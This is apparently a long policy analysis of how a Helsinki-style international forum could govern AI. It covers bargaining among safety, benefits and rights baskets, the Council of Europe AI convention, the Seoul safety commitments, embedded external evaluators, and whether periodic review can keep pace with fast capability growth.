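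The CSCE's negotiators dealt with a similar overlap by listing human rights among the principles in the security basket. An AI forum could likewise put some protections for users into its safety rules, whatever happened to the rest of the rights basket.

### A bargaining example

Suppose two states negotiate by consensus. State A is a rich democracy with a strong AI industry. State B wants more access to the technology and dislikes foreign criticism of its police. The invented numbers below show how much each state would gain or lose from each basket.

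| Text | State A | State B | Would it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | +3 | +1 | Yes |
| Benefits alone | −2 | +4 | No, A objects |
| Rights alone | +3 | −3 | No, B objects |
| All three together | +4 | +2 | Yes |

If the two states decide on each basket separately, they adopt only safety, and A gains 3 and B gains 1. If they decide on all three as a package, they adopt it and both gain more. Suppose instead that B would lose 6 from the rights commitments rather than 3. The package would leave B with a net loss of 1, so B would block it. Safety would then fail too, even though both states wanted it, unless the rules allowed them to adopt it alone.

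The package's extra gain comes entirely from exchanging benefits for rights, which is worth 1 to each state. The states could therefore adopt safety first and link only the other two baskets. In the original example, their payoffs would still be 4 and 2. If B lost 6 from the rights basket, the exchange would fail but the safety agreement would remain in place.

Including safety in the package would help A only if B would lose between 4 and 5 by accepting rights. B would then prefer safety alone, but would accept all three rather than get nothing. The range is narrow, so A would have to know B's loss very accurately to justify risking the safety agreement.

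If B disliked safety, perhaps because testing rules would slow its companies, safety would have to be paired with another basket to pass. If safety were worth −1 to B, pairing it with benefits would give A 1 and B 3, so the pair would pass. But B has a reason to pretend to dislike safety even if it doesn't, because with the original values the pair would give it 5, while safety alone would give it 1.

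The example also assumes that both states keep their promises. Suppose B will carry out only a share *q* of its rights commitments. Exchanging benefits for rights is then worth 3*q* − 2 to A, so A should agree only if it expects *q* to be more than two-thirds. If B would lose 6 by complying fully, the exchange is worth 4 − 6*q* to B, so B should agree only if it intends *q* to be less than two-thirds. They can then reach a deal only if A expects B to carry out more of its commitments than B intends to.

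When Soviet leaders signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975, they probably did not expect its humanitarian promises to cause them much trouble. Chinese leaders can learn from the Soviet example and are unlikely to be so relaxed about making similar promises.

### The General Assembly's two resolutions

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one led by the United States and the other by China. Zeng and colleagues list both among the UN's efforts to build a global framework. More than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored the American resolution, "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development", which was adopted in March. The Chinese resolution, on international co-operation on capacity-building, followed in July with more than 140 co-sponsors, and the United States supported it.

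The American resolution itself combined benefits, safety and rights. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) shows how it paired AI's potential to speed up development with the risks of "improper or malicious" design and use. The resolution also called on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in line with international human rights law. China's resolution focused much more on the gap between rich and poor countries. It asked for help with skills and technology, and for an open and non-discriminatory business environment. Chinese diplomats can cite that last request when they complain about American chip controls.

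Both resolutions left out military AI. Neither obliged any government to test a model, warn a neighbour about an incident or pay for anyone's computing power. A later report by the UN Secretary-General discussed voluntary ways to finance capacity-building.

Washington and Beijing had thus each supported the other's text within four months, without tying the two together. This is a fairly weak point in favour of separate adoption, because neither resolution is binding and both governments gave up almost nothing by supporting them. It is more interesting that China co-sponsored a text with a strong passage on human rights. It had done something similar in November 2021, when members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that opposes using AI for mass surveillance. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success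 Look Like?*, count 193 countries as supporters of the recommendation. China was a UNESCO member at the time, but the United States was not.

China can therefore accept the language of rights in a voluntary document. Its police still use AI to watch public places on a very large scale, which suggests that Chinese officials did not expect the recommendation to change much.

### The Council of Europe's convention

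The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, took the opposite approach and negotiated a separate, binding agreement on AI and rights. The OSCE could send non-voting representatives to the drafting committee, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

The convention's preamble opposes the use of AI for repression, including "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance and censorship practices" (Council of Europe (2024)). Its parties must ensure that public authorities and companies acting for them use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party must also address the risks from other companies' use of AI, but can choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles in full to private companies, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures".

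The convention has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use. Parties also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities will respect international law, including human rights law. Governments often justify spying on their critics as a matter of national security, so this exemption weakens the convention where a rights basket would matter most. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, told SecurityWeek that the principles were "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubted whether anyone could enforce them.

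These exemptions came out of negotiations among friendly governments. Hoxtell (2025) reports in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, while China, India and Russia were absent. The United States would accept binding rules only on public-sector use of AI, because Congress had not decided how to regulate companies. The Commission wanted the rules to cover companies by default, but had to settle for letting each party decide.

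The two sides' positions were reversed on national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover it, partly because a country such as China would then have to accept duties in that area before it could join. EU governments had given the Commission no mandate for this, and the Americans eventually gave way. Even governments with broadly similar values could agree only by leaving out much of what worried rights groups.

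By late October 2026, twenty states and the European Union had signed the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. They included Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, at a meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe (2026)). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four ratifications must come from members.

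Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) ("Signing is easy, keeping it is harder") reports the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation of why signing is easier than ratifying. Signing improves a government's reputation immediately, while ratification may require a vote in parliament and new domestic laws. Once the convention is in force, its parties will also meet to interpret it and monitor how members apply it. Some governments may not want to accept this oversight while their competitors remain free of it. Signing still has some legal effect, because signatories must not defeat the convention's purpose before they ratify.

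Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump, but expects the convention to enter into force eventually. The convention has also produced HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing an AI system's effects on rights, which a forum could use straight away. HUDERIA is open to states that have not signed the convention, and thirty countries took part in a training course on it in June 2025.

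The convention shows why a separate rights agreement may not be an adequate substitute for a rights basket. China had no reason to join the talks, since they offered it nothing in return. But a package might not have done better. Even if the participants had added access to computing power, China, or the EU's own members, might still have refused outside rules on intelligence work.

### Tying the baskets together

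McDonagh wants balanced progress across all the baskets of his new Helsinki process. The argument for doing this with AI is that rights usually lose out when governments negotiate them last. Once China has its safety agreement and poorer states have their computing time, a European government has little left to offer in exchange for a promise on surveillance. If all three were in a single text, that government could withhold agreement on the other two until it got the promise.

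No government has formally proposed a rights basket for AI, and Chinese officials do not appear to have responded to the idea, but their likely objection is fairly clear from other statements. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes drawing ideological lines or using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. A Chinese diplomat could therefore accept general words about rights and still object to a foreign government asking how the police in Xinjiang use facial recognition.

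China's own proposals concentrate on safety and benefits rather than rights. *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (Dzodin, 2025), an opinion piece for China Daily, highlights equal participation, shared technology and help with infrastructure and skills in China's 2025 action plan. The report by Zeng and colleagues, whose contributors are mostly Chinese, has chapters on safety, inclusiveness and responsibilities but none on rights. Its figures on AI incidents do include human rights and privacy, so the subject is not taboo.

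Hoxtell's account of the convention gives Beijing another reason for suspicion. If American officials supported a rights duty partly because it would keep China out, Chinese officials can reasonably wonder whether a rights basket would be meant to set standards that China could not meet.

The rights basket could divide the West as well as embarrass China, so China might not be the only objector. Given Vice President Vance's remarks in Paris about censorship, an American delegation could easily use the censorship item to attack European rules on online content, which European delegations would then have to defend.

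### Keeping rights out

Bayer would leave human rights out of her treaty because she expects arguments over values to get in the way. In the bargaining example, leaving rights out protects the safety agreement when including them would reduce B's payoff by 6, but it gives up a better deal when they would reduce it by only 3. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years could sensibly accept that tradeoff.

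Rights groups do not seem to have answered Bayer directly, but did answer a similar argument while governments were drafting the convention. ECNL (2023) argued that national security does not justify a blanket exception from human rights. It pointed out that under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a restriction on rights must have a clear basis in law and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Other groups, including AlgorithmWatch, warned that a general exemption could become cover for abuses. The same reasoning applies to a safety agreement that ignores rights, since a government could record what everyone asks an AI model and present this as compliance.

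Bayer could reply that existing human rights treaties would still apply. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but China, which signed it in 1998, has not. An agreement that encouraged governments to collect new kinds of data would therefore need at least some protections of its own. For example, governments could promise to use developers' safety records only to investigate dangerous uses, and to remove users' names from the incident reports they send abroad. Governments could make these promises without debating democracy, and the promises would also make developers and their customers more willing to report incidents.

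### Negotiating together, adopting separately

The remaining option is to run the three committees at the same time but let governments adopt each text when it is ready. A safety agreement would then not have to wait for one on rights, and negotiators could still trade concessions between benefits and rights. Both the CSCE's Final Act and the forum reconstructed earlier used a single document instead. The bargaining example supports separate adoption, at least where the main rivals already want the safety measures for their own reasons.

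Incident warnings and shared test methods probably meet that condition. A limit on the size of training runs probably does not, so a negotiator who wanted one would have to offer China something from the benefits basket in return.

The weakness of separate adoption is that the rights committee might never finish. In theory, it could offer help from the benefits basket in return for commitments on rights, but the states that most want benefits are often not the ones that other governments most want to restrain. Kenya might welcome computing time, whereas China already offers training and technology to others through WAICO. Making Kenya accept rules on surveillance in return for help would not limit surveillance in China, and African governments could fairly ask why only poor countries faced such conditions.

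China wants advanced chips more than anything else the United States could offer. It might make a real promise on rights if Washington relaxed its chip controls, but American officials treat chips as a security matter and would be more likely to trade them for limits on Chinese AI. Without chips, Western governments have little to offer Beijing in return for a promise that would require a major sacrifice.

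A first rights text would therefore have to consist mostly of promises that China would find easy to keep or has its own reasons to make. Protecting personal data from companies is a good candidate because China has had a law on this since 2021. The narrow promises suggested earlier, on researchers' travel and on employees who report dangers, are also possible, and both would help the safety basket. Limits on state surveillance would probably have to wait, as they would under Bayer's plan, but European governments could still raise the subject at every meeting of the rights committee.

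## Whether periodic review can keep promises and keep pace

Sceptics doubt that raising a subject such as surveillance at every review meeting would achieve much. They argue that a promise without legal force changes nothing, and that a conference every few years is too slow for a technology that changes within months.

### How the CSCE reviewed its promises

The Final Act created no court and no penalties. Its signatories promised only a "thorough exchange of views" on how they had carried it out. In practice, a delegate at a follow-up meeting could read out a promise, name someone another government had jailed or barred from emigrating, and ask why. The accused government could not use the consensus rule to block the question, because nobody needed permission to ask one. Soviet delegates often replied that foreigners were interfering in their country's internal affairs. Most working sessions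 were closed, but delegations briefed journalists, so both the question and the refusal to answer became public.

Diplomats could ask about particular people only if someone gave them names. The Soviet press had printed the whole Final Act, as the signatories had agreed, and some readers took it seriously. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to collect evidence of broken promises. They took statements from religious believers, prisoners' families and people who wanted to emigrate, compared each case with the Final Act, and sent reports to the governments that had signed it. The group produced nearly 200 reports in six years. Citizens in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia formed similar groups, and the US Congress set up a commission that published the reports in English.

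The Soviet authorities punished the members severely for this. By the time the Belgrade meeting opened in October 1977, the police had arrested Orlov and two other founders, Alexander Ginzburg and Anatoly Shcharansky. Arthur Goldberg, who led the American delegation, raised cases by name, which made some of his allies uneasy. Five months later the participants agreed on almost nothing except a few meetings of experts and a date for the next conference. Ten weeks after that, a Moscow court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. The group dissolved in 1982, when only three members were still free.

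Critics of the Final Act had plenty of evidence for years. Sean Howard, in an essay for the Act's fiftieth anniversary, repeats an American scholar's memory of protesters in Helsinki in 1985 carrying signs that read "Betrayal!" and "Appeasement!" The case for review depends mostly on what happened next. The Soviet authorities released Orlov in 1986 and many other political prisoners in 1987. At the end of the Vienna meeting in January 1989, participants agreed that any of them could ask another about a particular case at any time and expect a reply.

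*From Confidence-Building Measures to Arms Control and Disarmament in the Helsinki Process* (Kosaka, 2026) cites the historians Daniel Thomas and Sarah Snyder, who argue that the human-rights provisions helped to end the Cold War. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, had his own reasons for opening up the Soviet Union. The reviews kept bringing the prisoners' names to his attention, but it is hard to show that they would have led to many releases under his predecessors. A process that works only after a change of leader would be a weak safeguard against an urgent danger.

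### The promises made at Seoul

The closest evidence for AI comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed in Seoul in May 2024 and four more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 and to set out in it the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

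When the deadline came, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. The other eight included all three Chinese signatories.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they drew from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company had defined the most risk it would accept. Two further researchers checked the scores. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The benchmark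 was deliberately demanding, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

The scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than its document says. xAI, for instance, released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

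The latest update is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute collected public documents and survey answers on nine companies, and seven outside experts graded the companies. Of the seven companies that had signed at Seoul, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published frameworks, but Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had not, almost sixteen months after the deadline. The index also reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped earlier pledges, similar to the most important promise in the Seoul text, to pause if their models became too dangerous.

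The highest grade in the index was a C+, for Anthropic. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on AI risk and that several of its graders share its worries. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. These are fair reasons to be cautious about the grades, but anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

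An earlier set of promises had mixed results too. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied sixteen companies that had made eight commitments to the American government, most of them in 2023. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI at 83 and Apple at 13. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17 per cent. A company could score zero for a promise it had kept but not disclosed. Wang and colleagues also found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the commitments.

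The Seoul commitments had the same weakness, so these results are evidence about promises that no government reviewed. Researchers compared conduct with a signed text, roughly as the Moscow group had done, but no delegate then asked France about Mistral or China about Zhipu. Delegates to a Helsinki-style forum could have asked every year, though we can only guess whether that would have produced the missing frameworks.

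The prospect of legal penalties may have had more effect. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. A review may therefore help most by pressing governments to turn their political promises into domestic law.

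Incident reporting shows how the two could fit together. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the authorities, New York gives them 72 hours, and both require notice within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law requires anyone to tell a foreign government. The forum reconstructed earlier would have governments warn each other within three days, but California's authorities might not hear from the developer until day 15. Either the three days would have to run from when the government found out, or participants at a review meeting would have to press for a shorter domestic deadline.

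### Who could supply the evidence

Orlov's group could talk to witnesses, but most organisations that grade AI companies have to rely on what the companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute says that it must assume official reports are truthful. Employees know much more. Those who speak out in California face less danger than Soviet dissidents, who could be sent to labour camps, but they may lose their jobs or be sued. The institute's AI Safety Index criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

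Some outside evaluators have recently gained better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its results. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the six researchers have company laptops and office space. Anthropic cannot block their reports but can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

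Such access matters because dangerous behaviour can appear long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the argument seems right.

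But the terms vary widely. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties. The White House Accord, which six American companies signed on 29 September, calls for independent assessments, but the results go to a committee of each company's board, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

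Evaluators also need agreed standards for what counts as keeping a promise. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a body that would set benchmarks for their public safety commitments, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reports that the head of Cohere has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Governments could reduce that suspicion by agreeing on the benchmarks instead of leaving them to the companies, though this would take longer.

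At a review meeting, METR's reports could serve the same purpose as the Moscow group's. But no Chinese developer appears to have given an independent group comparable access. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. A Chinese delegate could therefore quote METR on Anthropic's failures, while an American delegate would have little to quote about DeepSeek. American officials might conclude that openness had only given their rival material to use against them. A forum could reduce this problem by reviewing both whether each government lets evaluators in and what the evaluators find.

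### Review without verification

The CSCE relied on review, in which governments are asked to explain themselves, until its members accepted inspections at Stockholm in 1986. Inspections are a form of verification, which lets others check what governments have done.

The difference affects how much a repeated meeting can achieve. The formula given earlier for keeping a promise assumed that others notice every breach. If they notice only with probability *d*, a state does better to keep its promise as long as

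*g* < *d* × *b* × *p* / (1 − *p*),

where *g* is still the gain from one breach, *b* the value of co-operation in each later round and *p* the chance of another round. With *p* at 0.9, the future is worth only 0.9 times *b* if one breach in ten comes to light, instead of nine times *b*, so a fairly small temptation would be enough. Extra meetings would not help much unless somebody brought evidence to them.

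Some breaches are easy to notice without inspectors. In 1981 the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise, Zapad-81, without saying how many troops would take part. The American government could complain because it could see the exercise taking place. The table shows whether breaches of possible AI promises would be as easy to notice.

| Promise | How outsiders might notice a breach | Could review work alone? |
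|---|---|---|
| Make developers publish safety frameworks | The document is missing | Yes |
| Warn a country that an AI system has attacked its computers | The victim finds the attack and has received no warning | Often, if the victim can trace the attack |
| Admit independent evaluators | The evaluators say what they could not see | Mostly |
| Give notice of very large training runs | A leak, or unusual activity at a data centre | Rarely |
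| Stay below a ceiling on training | The same, and both sides have more reason to hide it | No |

Parties can evade a promise even when inspectors check compliance. In *European Security in Flux*, the retired Swiss ambassador Fred Tanner (2025) writes that Western governments have accused Russia of splitting large exercises into smaller ones to avoid the notice that the Vienna Document requires. A developer could similarly divide its training into several runs, each just under the threshold. Delegates at a review could ask about a suspicious pattern, but someone would need access to computing records to settle the matter.

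The CSCE later created a procedure that falls between review and verification. Since 1991, ten states acting together have been able to send experts to investigate a particularly serious threat to human rights in another state, even if that state objects. Sixteen states used a version of this procedure in 2018 over abuses in Chechnya. Russia would not co-operate, so the expert wrote his report from documents and interviews with witnesses elsewhere. Ten governments in an AI forum could commission a similar report on an incident. It would be less reliable than an inspection, but the government concerned could not veto it.

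Limits on training would require verification. Kosaka recalls that the Soviet Union rejected on-site inspection as espionage for decades, and governments could easily make the same objection to foreign inspectors in their AI laboratories. A possible first step is for each government to require developers to admit domestic evaluators on terms like METR's and to send the published reports to the forum. Rival governments could then question the reports, although the United States and China might not trust each other's evaluators.

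### Eleven years, or four months

Eleven years passed between the Final Act and the agreement on inspections at Stockholm. According to Kosaka's account, France proposed the conference in January 1978, but the participants did not agree on its mandate until September 1983. Deciding what to negotiate therefore took more than half of the eleven years, while the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland damaged relations. Different procedures could have saved some of that time, but probably not most of it.

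Slow talks can still be useful while they last. When the Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, every other East–West arms negotiation had stopped. The conference gave the American and Soviet foreign ministers a place to meet. Tanner, the former ambassador, thinks the CSCE's deliberately slow and informal process gave it the flexibility to bridge Cold War divisions.

AI developers work to a very different timetable. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes with 50 per cent success. From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months, but it has grown faster lately. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), put the doubling time at 4.2 months for a stricter version requiring 80 per cent success. Anthropic's *When AI builds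 itself* (2026) put it at roughly four months. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave only 89 days for the period since 2024, though METR later corrected some recent results downwards.

About three years passed between one CSCE follow-up meeting and the next. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow over that interval and shorter ones if either trend continued.

| Interval | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
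|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| One year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| Two years | 64 times | 11 times |
| Three years | 512 times (nine doublings) | 35 times (about five doublings) |

If models could complete one-hour tasks when governments signed an agreement, three years later they could complete tasks that take about a working week on the slower trend, or three months of full-time work on the faster one. Delegates would be reviewing promises written for much weaker systems.

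METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest model on its chart in May had already reached that limit, so this measure cannot show whether the trend has continued since. The time horizon also measures software work, and a 512-fold increase in it does not necessarily mean a proportional increase in danger.

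Promises also go out of date at different speeds. A promise to warn the victim of an attack would make as much sense after nine doublings as before. A definition of "frontier model" based on the amount of computation could be obsolete within a year as training becomes more efficient. The founders could put the longer-lasting promises in the main text and leave numbers and definitions to an annex that is easier to change.

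### Faster ways to meet

An annual review would reduce the growth between meetings from 512-fold to eightfold on the faster trend. It would need a fixed closing date and should be able to end without an agreed text, so that it doesn't drag on as the Madrid meeting did. Small foreign ministries would struggle to prepare every year, so they would depend on outside groups for evidence.

A standing expert group could work faster still, though governments are much more willing to let experts describe risks than to let them change rules. The International AI Safety Report already publishes updates between its main editions. Its *Second Key Update* (2025) had an advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, but it did not endorse any policy.

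The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a compromise. Its executive council can recommend a technical change to the treaty's annexes, and the change is approved unless a member objects within 90 days. An AI forum could adopt its experts' definitions the same way. One government could still block a change, but it would have to object openly before a deadline rather than let the discussion drag on.

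The Finnish and Norwegian leaders have suggested convening states when a model crosses a capability threshold. This would tie meetings to advances in the technology, but evaluators would need tests that could still distinguish between strong models. METR's difficulty measuring time horizons above 16 hours shows how quickly a good test can stop being useful. An incident is a simpler trigger, because a government could call the meeting itself after an attack on its hospitals or power grid.

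The Vienna Document already lets a state worried about unusual military activity demand an explanation within 48 hours and then request a meeting within another 48. Ukraine used this procedure in February 2022 to ask about the Russian troops near its border. Russia gave no satisfactory answer, skipped the meeting, and invaded on 24 February. An AI forum with the same rule could show a government within days that its rival would not explain an attack, but that government would still have to decide for itself how to respond.
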